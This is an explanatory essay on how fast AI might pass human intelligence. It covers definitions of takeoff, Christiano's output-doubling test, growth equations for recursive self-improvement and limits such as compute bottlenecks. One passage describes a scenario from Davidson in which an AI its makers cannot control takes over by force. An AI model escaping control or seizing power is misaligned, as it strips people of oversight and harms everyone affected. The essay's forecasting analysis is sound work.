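# Gradual or sudden: how AI could pass human intelligence, and what follows if AI agents have different goals

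## What "gradual" and "sudden" mean

In writing about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued for decades over whether takeoff would be one abrupt event or a gradual, uneven process involving many AI systems with different aims. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "fast", "slow", "sudden" and "gradual" have each meant several things. Two people who expect the same next ten years can therefore describe them in opposite terms.

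*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), defines the start of the period as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and the end as superintelligence. To count as superintelligent, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. It must also do this in virtually every field, so AlphaGo, which beats every human at the board game Go but does nothing else, doesn't count. Other writers require only that a machine beat the cleverest individual human, and this lower threshold makes for a shorter takeoff.

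The core of a current AI system is a *model*, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. To *train* a model, developers have it repeatedly predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce its errors. They then train it further on human feedback and on practice tasks such as programming problems, strengthening whatever behaviour scores well. An AI *agent* is a model that works in a loop with tools. It receives a goal, takes a step such as running a program or searching the web, reads the result and chooses the next step. One model can run as thousands of agents at once if there is enough *compute*, the computing power used to train and run models and test research ideas. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule.

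### From Good to Bostrom

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good set out the core argument for why machines might quickly surpass people. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

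The argument has a direction but no speed. Nothing in it fixes how much better each machine is than the one before, or how long each round of design takes. A chain of improvements that lasted two centuries would fit Good's premises as well as one that lasted a weekend. (Whether the chain keeps going at all depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find, which Good's short version leaves open.)

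In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected each generation of machines to take less time to arrive than the last, until existing ways of predicting the world stopped working. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind that differs from ours only in its speed, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He doubted that a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would add up to one human insight.

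In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI project could outpace the rest of the world. They considered both how fast AI would advance and who would lead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom then defined takeoff speed in the book *Superintelligence* (2014), and most later writers start from that definition. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an overview of the competing terms, Bostrom cared about the difference because it affects how much time people have to react. Over decades, governments can respond to new developments and developers can test slightly stronger systems one after another, but neither is possible over hours.

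### Five questions inside "fast or slow"

Bostrom's scale measures only how long the transition takes, and that depends on where the measurement starts and ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, measures from when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, that takes 18 months in the paper's model. Tom Davidson, a researcher who built one of the most detailed models of takeoff, starts much earlier. The *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) measures from when AI could readily take over a fifth of all cognitive tasks to when it could take over all of them. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, and "readily" means that firms could profitably make the switch within a year of trying. Davidson predicted that this transition would take about three years.

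The figures of eighteen months and three years could describe the same course of events, because one count begins partway through the other. Both fall in Bostrom's "moderate" band, and much of the recent dispute between "fast" and "slow" concerns speeds within that band.

Continuity is about whether ability rises along a predictable curve or leaps far above its earlier trend. We can infer little from it about how long the rise takes, as two invented curves illustrate. On both curves, human-level AI scores 1 and superintelligence scores 1,000.

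On one curve, the score has doubled every month for years. It passes 1 in January and 1,000 in November, after ten doublings that multiply it by 1,024. It never jumps, so anyone who had plotted the earlier scores could have predicted when it would pass 1,000. On the other curve, the score stays at 1 for fifteen years, jumps to 30 in a day when somebody finds a new method, stays there for twenty years, and then jumps to 1,000. That takeoff lasts thirty-five years, and no trend line would have predicted either jump. People on the smooth curve have warning but hardly any time to use it, while those on the jumpy curve have two decades to adapt between shocks but are unprepared for each one.

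People in the field take the smooth but short case seriously. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a summary of the 2023 work, Davidson assumed no discontinuities and still gave a probability of about 15% that takeoff would last less than a year, and about 60% that it would last less than five. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which you wouldn't want to ski down even though every point on it is only slightly higher or lower than the points a millimetre away.

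Both curves oversimplify by giving AI a single score, when real ability is uneven across tasks, or "jagged". Genewein and colleagues list a 2026 proof by OpenAI's systems that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under an outside force, yet they class current models as not general enough to be AGI. They expect the first AGI to be already superhuman at many tasks when it reaches the level of the median person on the rest. If they are right, takeoff will have no clear starting date, and could be nearly over in mathematics before it begins in, say, running a company. They also suspect that a series of large changes across science and technology is a more accurate picture than one great step at AGI.

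Takeoffs also differ in how many actors are at the front. An 18-month takeoff could happen inside one company with a two-year lead, or in five companies a few weeks apart, and the politics would be very different. Counting AI systems isn't enough to work out the number of actors. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026) rejects the old idea of a single enormous mind and expects an explosion that is "plural, social, and deeply entangled with its forebears", meaning humans. But Genewein and colleagues point out that one superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel. A million agents might count as many minds and still be a single actor if they all answer to one company.

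The remaining distinction is between what AI can do and what it has done to the world. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workplaces use it widely; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. The gaps between these dates can be long or short. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing, but software spreads faster because it uses existing networks, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045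 may both be right.

Davidson calls the two versions "capabilities takeoff" and "impact takeoff" and argues that either can be faster. Regulation and safety worries might slow the adoption of a sudden advance, so that its economic effects spread over decades. Or rules might keep AI's economic effect near zero while its abilities grow over a long period, until a system that its makers cannot control takes over by force and the effects arrive all at once. Davidson thinks impact takeoff probably matters more and is harder to forecast, because more things influence it.

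### Christiano's output-doubling test

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed the best-known test of takeoff speed. It measures impact using world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Takeoff counts as slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. It counts as fast if the first one-year doubling happens without an earlier four-year doubling.

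The four-year doubling has to be complete before the one-year doubling begins. Any growing economy that doubles in one year has also at least doubled over the four years ending on the same date, so without this requirement every takeoff would count as gradual.

An economy that doubles in four years at a steady pace grows about 19% a year ($2^{1/4} \approx 1.19$), and one that doubles in a year grows 100%. The table compares these two thresholds with doubling times from Davidson's report, which draws on a long-run reconstruction of world output. The growth rates in the table are calculated from the doubling times.

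| Period | Time for world output to double | Equivalent annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Around 1820 | 223 years | 0.3% |
| Around 1913 | 33 years | 2.1% |
| 1962 to 1977 | 15 years | 4.7% |
| 2000 to 2019 | 19 years | 3.7% |
| Four-year doubling in Christiano's test | 4 years | 19% |
| One-year doubling in Christiano's test | 1 year | 100% |

A "slow" takeoff is slow only compared with a fast one, and it would not give people generations to adjust. Growth in its opening phase is about four times the fastest on record. A takeoff that only just counts as slow, with four years of 19% growth and then one of 100%, quadruples world output in five years, whereas the quadrupling that ended in 2019 took 42. Davidson separately chose 20% annual growth as the point at which people would be struggling to keep up with developments, and this takeoff nearly reaches that rate before its fastest year. In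 Bostrom's terms, it would be a moderate takeoff.

The test distinguishes takeoffs by how abruptly growth speeds up. In 2017, Christiano's best guess was that each doubling would take about half as long as the one before (24 years, then 12, 6, 3 and so on). A fast takeoff would skip most of those steps. Davidson expected something in between, with a couple of doublings three or four times as fast as the ones before them, but put the chance of a single doubling being over eight times as fast as the one before at more than 20%.

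Economic growth has mostly been gradual. The research group AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found them only before 3000 BC. One came between 4000 and 3000 BC, and another most likely came between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the time farming began. A fast takeoff would therefore be the first such jump in five thousand years.

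The pattern is fairly weak evidence, though. Estimates of ancient output are very rough, and the record contains only a handful of real accelerations.

Any test based on output also has a problem. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a short critique of the test, splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. While the AI part is small, even very rapid growth in it barely shows in the total. Suppose, for illustration, that AI accounts for 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest of the economy grows at 3%. World output grew by about 4% in the previous year. Over the next three years it grows by 12%, then by 83%, and then more than fivefold. The first one-year doubling begins about a month into the second year, when output is only about a quarter higher than it was four years earlier. This takeoff is therefore fast by Christiano's test, even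 though the AI sector grew at a constant rate throughout.

Economic output can also understate what AI is able to do. Houses need timber and land however much thinking goes into them, and in Davidson's model even unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold until technology improves or people build more physical equipment. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might then fall far short of doubling output. Davidson reports output figures but therefore relies mainly on measures of ability, and warns that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities exist.

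## How AI that improves AI could speed itself up

Research on AI software mostly needs thinking and compute, and AI can supply a growing share of the thinking. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next ones. I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 but did not say how fast it would run. Economists and computer scientists have since modelled it with equations that show when it would speed up and when it would die out.

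### One trip around the loop

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has an idea for a better training method. They write the code, try the method on a small model, read the results, and decide whether to use it in the next large training run. AI agents can already do parts of this work. If the method succeeds, the company gets a cheaper or more capable model, which it can use to work on the next idea.

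If a new method halves the compute needed to run a model of a given ability, an AI company can run twice as many copies on the same computers, which doubles its AI research staff. It could instead use the freed compute to train a more capable model, which would give it better researchers.

AI can also drive a similar loop through hardware, by helping to design chips and the machines that make them. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, treats software as one of three possible loops. A company can use better software almost immediately, but new chips need factories, which take years to build. Most recent modelling therefore concerns a *software intelligence explosion*, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress that needs no growth in computer hardware or human staff.

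*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026, is the most prominent case for taking this possibility seriously. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to a news report on the paper, *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

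Chan and colleagues estimate how large an AI research staff could be. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, and the paper counts that output as one researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as a top researcher would need no more compute to run than today's systems, and it counts all of OpenAI's compute for running models, including what now serves customers.

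A staff of millions of AIs would speed up research, but progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement enlarged the AI workforce enough to make up for the next one being harder to find.

### The growth equation

Let $A$ stand for the quality of AI software. The standard model is

$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^p$

The left side is the speed at which $A$ rises, $k$ is a constant, and the power $p$ determines how much an improvement in $A$ helps to produce further improvement. The table shows calculated results for four values of $p$. In every row, $A$ initially grows at 10% a year.

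| $p$ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | Infinite after 10 years |

When $p$ is below 1, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When $p$ is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. When $p$ is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and the curve goes to infinity at a definite date. Mathematicians call that point a *singularity*, which here means only that the equation has no finite answer at that date.

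We can get a value for $p$ from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In Jones's model, technology improves according to

$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$

where $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is how productive each one is.

The exponent $\lambda$ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort, which economists call "stepping on toes". If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them work on the same idea or wait for each other's results.

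The exponent $\beta$ (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, an effect called "fishing out". If $\beta$ is above zero, the percentage growth of $A$ slows as $A$ rises, unless the research team grows. If $\beta$ is 1, for example, a team of fixed size adds the same amount to $A$ every year, so the percentage growth of $A$ halves each time $A$ doubles. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to exponential growth in the population, and with it the number of researchers.

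AI could provide researchers without any growth in population. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the step that recent models take. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, assumes that AI does all the research and that $A$ measures how efficiently AI software uses compute. The amount of research labour is then the compute available, $C$, multiplied by that efficiency, so $L = CA$. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

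$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta (CA)^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta} = k A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$

where $k$ stands for $\delta C^{\lambda}$. With compute held fixed, $k$ is a constant, and this is the standard model with $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. A rise in $A$ now has two opposing effects. It brings in more researchers, which adds $\lambda$ to the exponent, and it leaves them with harder problems, which takes away $\beta$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

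In earlier work, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, two of the 22 authors, express the same condition as a ratio. This ratio, the *returns to research* $r = \lambda/\beta$, is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If $r$ is 2, a doubling of effort makes software four times as efficient. Progress driven by AI labour accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

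Ord's paper uses the letter $r$ for the exponent called $p$ here. This is easy to confuse with Eth and Davidson's $r$ because both have their threshold at 1, but the two quantities differ away from it. With $\lambda = 1$, an Eth and Davidson $r$ of 1.5 corresponds to a $p$ of about 1.33, and an $r$ of 0.7 to a $p$ of about 0.57.

The size of $r$ makes a large difference over several doublings. With $\lambda = 1$ again, $\beta = 1/r$, and each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{1-1/r}$. At $r = 1.5$ this factor is about 1.26, so each doubling takes about 0.79 times as long as the last. At $r = 0.7$ it is about 0.74, so each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long.

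If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the next two take about 9.5 and 7.6 months at $r = 1.5$, and about 16 and 22 months at $r = 0.7$. Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, take a little over four years at $r = 1.5$ and more than fifty years at $r = 0.7$.

This calculation leaves out any jump at the start. If AI took over all of the research at once, progress might immediately become several times faster, and then speed up or slow down according to $r$. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* therefore treats the initial speed-up as a separate quantity. If the initial speed-up were large but $r were below 1, progress would surge and then fade, and for a few years the surge could be hard to tell from an explosion.

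(The model also describes growing numbers of AI researchers more directly than growing intelligence. Ord calls its result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a rough lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors cleverer.)

### How researchers have estimated $r$

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, so researchers estimate $r$ from the history of human research by comparing the growth in research effort with the improvement in software. Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), published by the research group Epoch AI.

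Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied three fields: computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error) and language models. They measured effort by counting the papers published in each field. To measure results, they used estimates of how quickly each field had reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance. If 2025 models need a third of the compute that 2024 models needed to perform equally well, the software has become three times as efficient.

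Chan and colleagues report central estimates of $r$ from 1.2 to 1.9 across the three fields. All are above the threshold, but the ranges around them are wide. For language models, the 90% range is about 1.07 to 3.21. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, both include values at which progress would slow down.

Even these ranges probably understate the uncertainty, because they are calculated as if the data and the model were correct. A count of papers on language models misses work from other fields that language models use. For example, the "residual connection", a way of passing information around a layer of a neural network, came largely from computer vision. The measure of results is also crude. Ho and Whitfill use a single average rate of improvement for each field, which forces them to assume that progress was constant.

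They also tried a different measure of effort, using OpenAI's figures from late 2022 onwards. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its compute about 3.7-fold, while software for language models became about three times as efficient each year. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and staff for the rest, $r$ comes out just under 1. So the same field can fall on either side of the threshold, depending on how one measures effort. This measure leaves out academic research that OpenAI learned from. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise $r$.

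The estimate may also be too high because, as Chan and colleagues point out, the historical data come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some inventions, such as the transformer, the design behind current language models, bring large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones with little. The data may therefore overstate how much progress software research would have produced if compute had stood still. Ho and Whitfill calculate that one plausible adjustment for fixed compute cuts all their estimates by a factor of three, to below 1.

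But the estimates could be too low. Most leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools for it to work with. They may also undervalue intelligence. If a thousand mediocre researchers can't replace one brilliant one, a smarter model adds more to research than a headcount would suggest.

I don't think anyone can rule out $r$ being above 1 on this evidence, or being below it.

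### A year's progress in five weeks

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly progress could accelerate. News reports on the paper mentioned a year's worth of advances arriving within weeks. In the calculation, progress reaches that pace only about a year and a half after AI has taken over all AI research, and only if $r$ stays high and nothing else holds progress back.

Averaging the three fields' central estimates gives $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements currently take to double training efficiency. After about nine doublings, which take 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as today.

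The $\lambda$ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than twice as fast, as if researchers never got in each other's way. Jones's model puts $\lambda$ at 1 or less, and Ho and Whitfill call such high values unrealistic. They hope that the ratio $r$ is more reliable than either exponent. If we keep $r$ the same and lower $\lambda$ to 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

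The result depends more on $r$. With $\lambda$ still at 1, the speed-up takes about 14 months at $r = 1.9$ and about three years at $r = 1.2$, and it never happens at $r = 0.7$. The $r = 1.2$ case also needs twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement in software, and there may not be that much improvement left.

The calculation is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and assumes no initial speed-up when the AI workforce arrives. But it leaves out limits on compute and data, tasks that AI can't yet do, and steps that simply take time. The paper discusses all of these and describes the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. It concludes only that a software intelligence explosion is consistent with what we know, and does not predict one.

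In Chan and colleagues' equation, each doubling takes less time than the last, and software quality becomes infinite in about month 19, two months after the tenfold speed-up. They acknowledge that this can't happen, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only run so fast.

### Ord's correction

In a paper published a month earlier, Ord examines where that infinity comes from. In the standard model, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation, and that in more realistic models growth can be faster than exponential without leading to a singularity.

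Growth can be faster than any exponential while $A$ stays finite on every date. This happens if the speed of progress is proportional to $A \log A$, which grows slightly more slowly than $A^p$. For example, $A$ could be the number of AI researchers, with each becoming a little more productive as the total rises because they learn from each other. $A$ might then go from 10 to 100 in one period, to 10,000 in the next and to 100 million in the one after, with the number of zeros doubling each time.

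Ord admits that this case is narrow, and that a little duplicated effort or fishing out would be enough to spoil it. The more important argument is that improvements take time to feed back into research, whereas the standard equation assumes that even tiny ones do so instantly. A system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can contribute to its successor. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the *generation time*.

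Suppose each generation takes a year and adds $A^2$ to software quality, where $A$ is the current level. Starting from 1, quality goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. It grows much faster than exponentially, but it never reaches infinity, because only a finite number of generations fit before any date and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version of this rule, $dA/dt = A^2$, reaches infinity at the end of the first year, when the step-by-step version has only reached 2.

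Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations get shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose AIs do the research that doubles computer speed, and they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year because the AIs now think twice as fast. The third takes half a year, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take 4 years in total.

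Even if the time each generation of AI takes shrinks towards zero, infinitely many generations won't fit into a finite time if it shrinks too slowly. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, the fourth a quarter, and so on. A thousand generations then take about 7.5 years and a million take about 14, and the total keeps growing without limit.

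Ord's singularity theorem puts these points together. Let $T_n$ be the length of generation $n$, and let $\Delta A_n$ be the improvement it brings. There is a singularity if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- The generation times $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \dots$ add up to a finite total.
- The improvements $\Delta A_1 + \Delta A_2 + \Delta A_3 + \dots$ add up to more than any finite amount.

Without the first condition, only finitely many generations happen before any given date. Without the second, $A$ stays below some ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If both hold, the generation times add up to a finite total, and $A$ passes every finite level before that much time has passed.

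Exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. Even gigantic improvements produce no singularity if generation times shrink too slowly, but small and diminishing improvements can be enough if those times shrink fast enough. How short the loop can become therefore matters most, and $r$ doesn't measure that.

This also limits what we could learn from watching an explosion begin. Suppose some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would never become infinite, even though rising growth rates like these point to a coming singularity on the standard model. A measured $r$ above 1 can't show that a singularity is coming either, because it describes only the range over which it was measured. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation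 times.

### A floor on generation time

Ord doubts that generation times can come near zero. An agent can rewrite the instructions and tools around it in seconds, but if the model underneath stays the same, the gains soon run out. A better method for the main training of a model takes months to produce gains, and a new technology for making chips can take decades. AI might shorten each of these improvement loops considerably, but each probably has a minimum length.

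A minimum doubling time would prevent a singularity, but growth could still be fast. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than a month. The doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and then one month each. At the end of the fourth year, when speed becomes infinite in the original example, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start. A year later they are about 260,000 times as fast as at the start, provided there is still room for improvement.

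The same consideration applies to the five-week scenario. At ten times today's pace, software would double in efficiency about every two weeks. The largest training runs now take three months or more, long enough for almost seven doublings. To keep up that pace, each new model would have to improve efficiency roughly a hundredfold, or companies would have to find much faster ways to turn research into better AI. More efficient training and repeated upgrades to an existing model could help, but Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much.

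If there is a floor on how short generations can get, and each generation improves AI by a similar percentage, Ord expects an explosion to pass through four phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential progress. As AI takes over more of the work, generations get shorter and the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. Once generations are as short as they can be, the growth rate stops climbing and progress becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, improvements become hard to find and ability levels off.

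The plateau could be at almost any height. Ord lists several things that might determine the height, including the physical limits of computing, the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, a lack of training data in some subjects, and weaknesses in the AI that started the process. An explosion could therefore stop well short of the best possible intelligence, and two explosions with different starting points might stop at different levels.

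Ord points out that progress could be dangerous without continuously accelerating. If AI made research ten times as fast and then never sped it up again, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

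## What could slow the feedback loop

The simple growth equation assumes that AI does all the research and that research needs nothing else. In practice, research also needs computers for experiments, time for training runs to finish, and a way to tell whether a new method works, and AI can't yet do every part of the research. Any of these limits could keep the loop from accelerating.

### Too little compute for experiments

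If an AI company suddenly gained a million automated researchers, it would still have only its existing computers for their experiments. How much this would slow research depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and *complements* if it mostly doesn't. Thought can substitute for computing power if good researchers can pick out the few experiments worth running, or learn as much from small experiments as from large ones. Thought and computing power are complements if every promising idea needs its own large test.

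Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, $\sigma$ (sigma). Inputs are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. A standard formula for research output $F$, with compute $K$ and labour $L$ given equal weight, is

$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$

The table gives calculated values of $F$ when compute stays at 1 and labour grows. Output starts at 1 in every row.

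| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | just under 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

At $\sigma = 0.5$, output never quite doubles, however many AI researchers the company adds.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) show that if $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion still depends on whether AI labour grows faster than ideas get harder to find. If $\sigma$ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a fixed team of humans could set one off without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

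To estimate $\sigma$, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and a company that can easily substitute compute for employees should respond by using much more compute per employee. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee should rise by $\sigma$%. They estimated $\sigma$ at 2.58, which makes compute and employees strong substitutes.

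Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of units of compute. Researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, which have grown enormously. They divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, and estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. In theory, $\sigma$ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

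An invented example shows how the same history can support both answers. Suppose wages stay the same, compute becomes ten times cheaper, and a company responds by using 100 times as much of it per employee. Use has risen a hundredfold after a tenfold fall in price, so $\sigma$ is 2. But suppose the largest models also come to need 100 times as much compute. Each near-frontier experiment then uses 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs just as many per employee despite the higher price, so $\sigma$ is 0.

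We can't tell from the data which version is right. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments by assumption, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The first estimate depends heavily on how they calculated compute prices. With a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the line.

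More efficient algorithms wouldn't remove this limit by themselves, because they improve the experiments and the frontier models by the same proportion. AI would also have to keep getting better at using ever smaller experiments to predict how a method will work at full size.

### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Research tasks can be complements as well. If AI writes code instantly but people still have to choose the research questions, the pace of research depends on how fast people choose. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects this to last. He argues that AI can do anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that the work between tasks is essential and hard to formalise. AI now writes nearly all the code at many software companies, yet these companies release new versions only moderately faster.

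Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, turns this idea into a model. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, objects that the standard growth equation treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks and tracks two things. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. *Efficiency* is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on those tasks. (If a model writes better code at the same cost, the model counts that as efficiency.)

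Both depend on the level of AI technology, $A$. When $A$ rises by 1%, the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by $\mu$%, and efficiency rises by $\eta$%. Let $L$ be the number of human researchers, $X$ the AI labour that the company's compute can supply, measured in human researchers, and $\alpha$ the share of tasks AI can do. Total research effort $R$ then has two ceilings:

$R \le L + X \qquad \text{and} \qquad R \le \frac{L}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$

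Here $\sigma$ measures how easily one research task substitutes for another. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for the equivalent of 5,000 more. The first ceiling limits it to the work of 6,000 people. Teaching AI more tasks doesn't raise that limit, because the same compute is then divided among more tasks. Now suppose compute is unlimited but AI can do only half the tasks. The people concentrate on the other half, and the second ceiling limits the company to 5.9 times as much research as its people could do without AI. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the second ceiling rises to about 370 times.

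For an explosion, both ceilings have to rise fast enough to outrun the growing difficulty of new ideas. With $\lambda$ and $\beta$ as before, the conditions are

$r_E = \frac{\lambda\eta}{\beta} > 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_C = \frac{\lambda\mu}{(1-\sigma)\beta} > 1$

The efficiency return $r_E$ is much like $r$ in the simpler model. The capability return $r_C$ is the number of times the second ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Whether progress accelerates in the long run depends on the lower of the two, however high the other is. AI never takes over every task in this model, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks quickly enough.

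Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent trends. Each year, the compute needed for a fixed task has fallen about 2.5-fold, while research staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold. This gives an efficiency return of 1.07 doublings of efficiency per doubling of research staff, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from the *time horizon*. This is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that AI completes with 50% probability. On software and research tasks set by the evaluation organisation METR, the time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. The spread of task lengths in METR's tests suggests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth in the time horizon to better software and the rest to more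 compute. The resulting capability return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. This estimate relies on METR's 96 tasks having roughly the same mix of long and short work as real AI research.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. The efficiency return was lower than the capability return in 80% of the simulations. The median capability return was only 2.01, because some input ranges extend further below their central values than above them. The 49% depends on the chosen ranges, and Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion.

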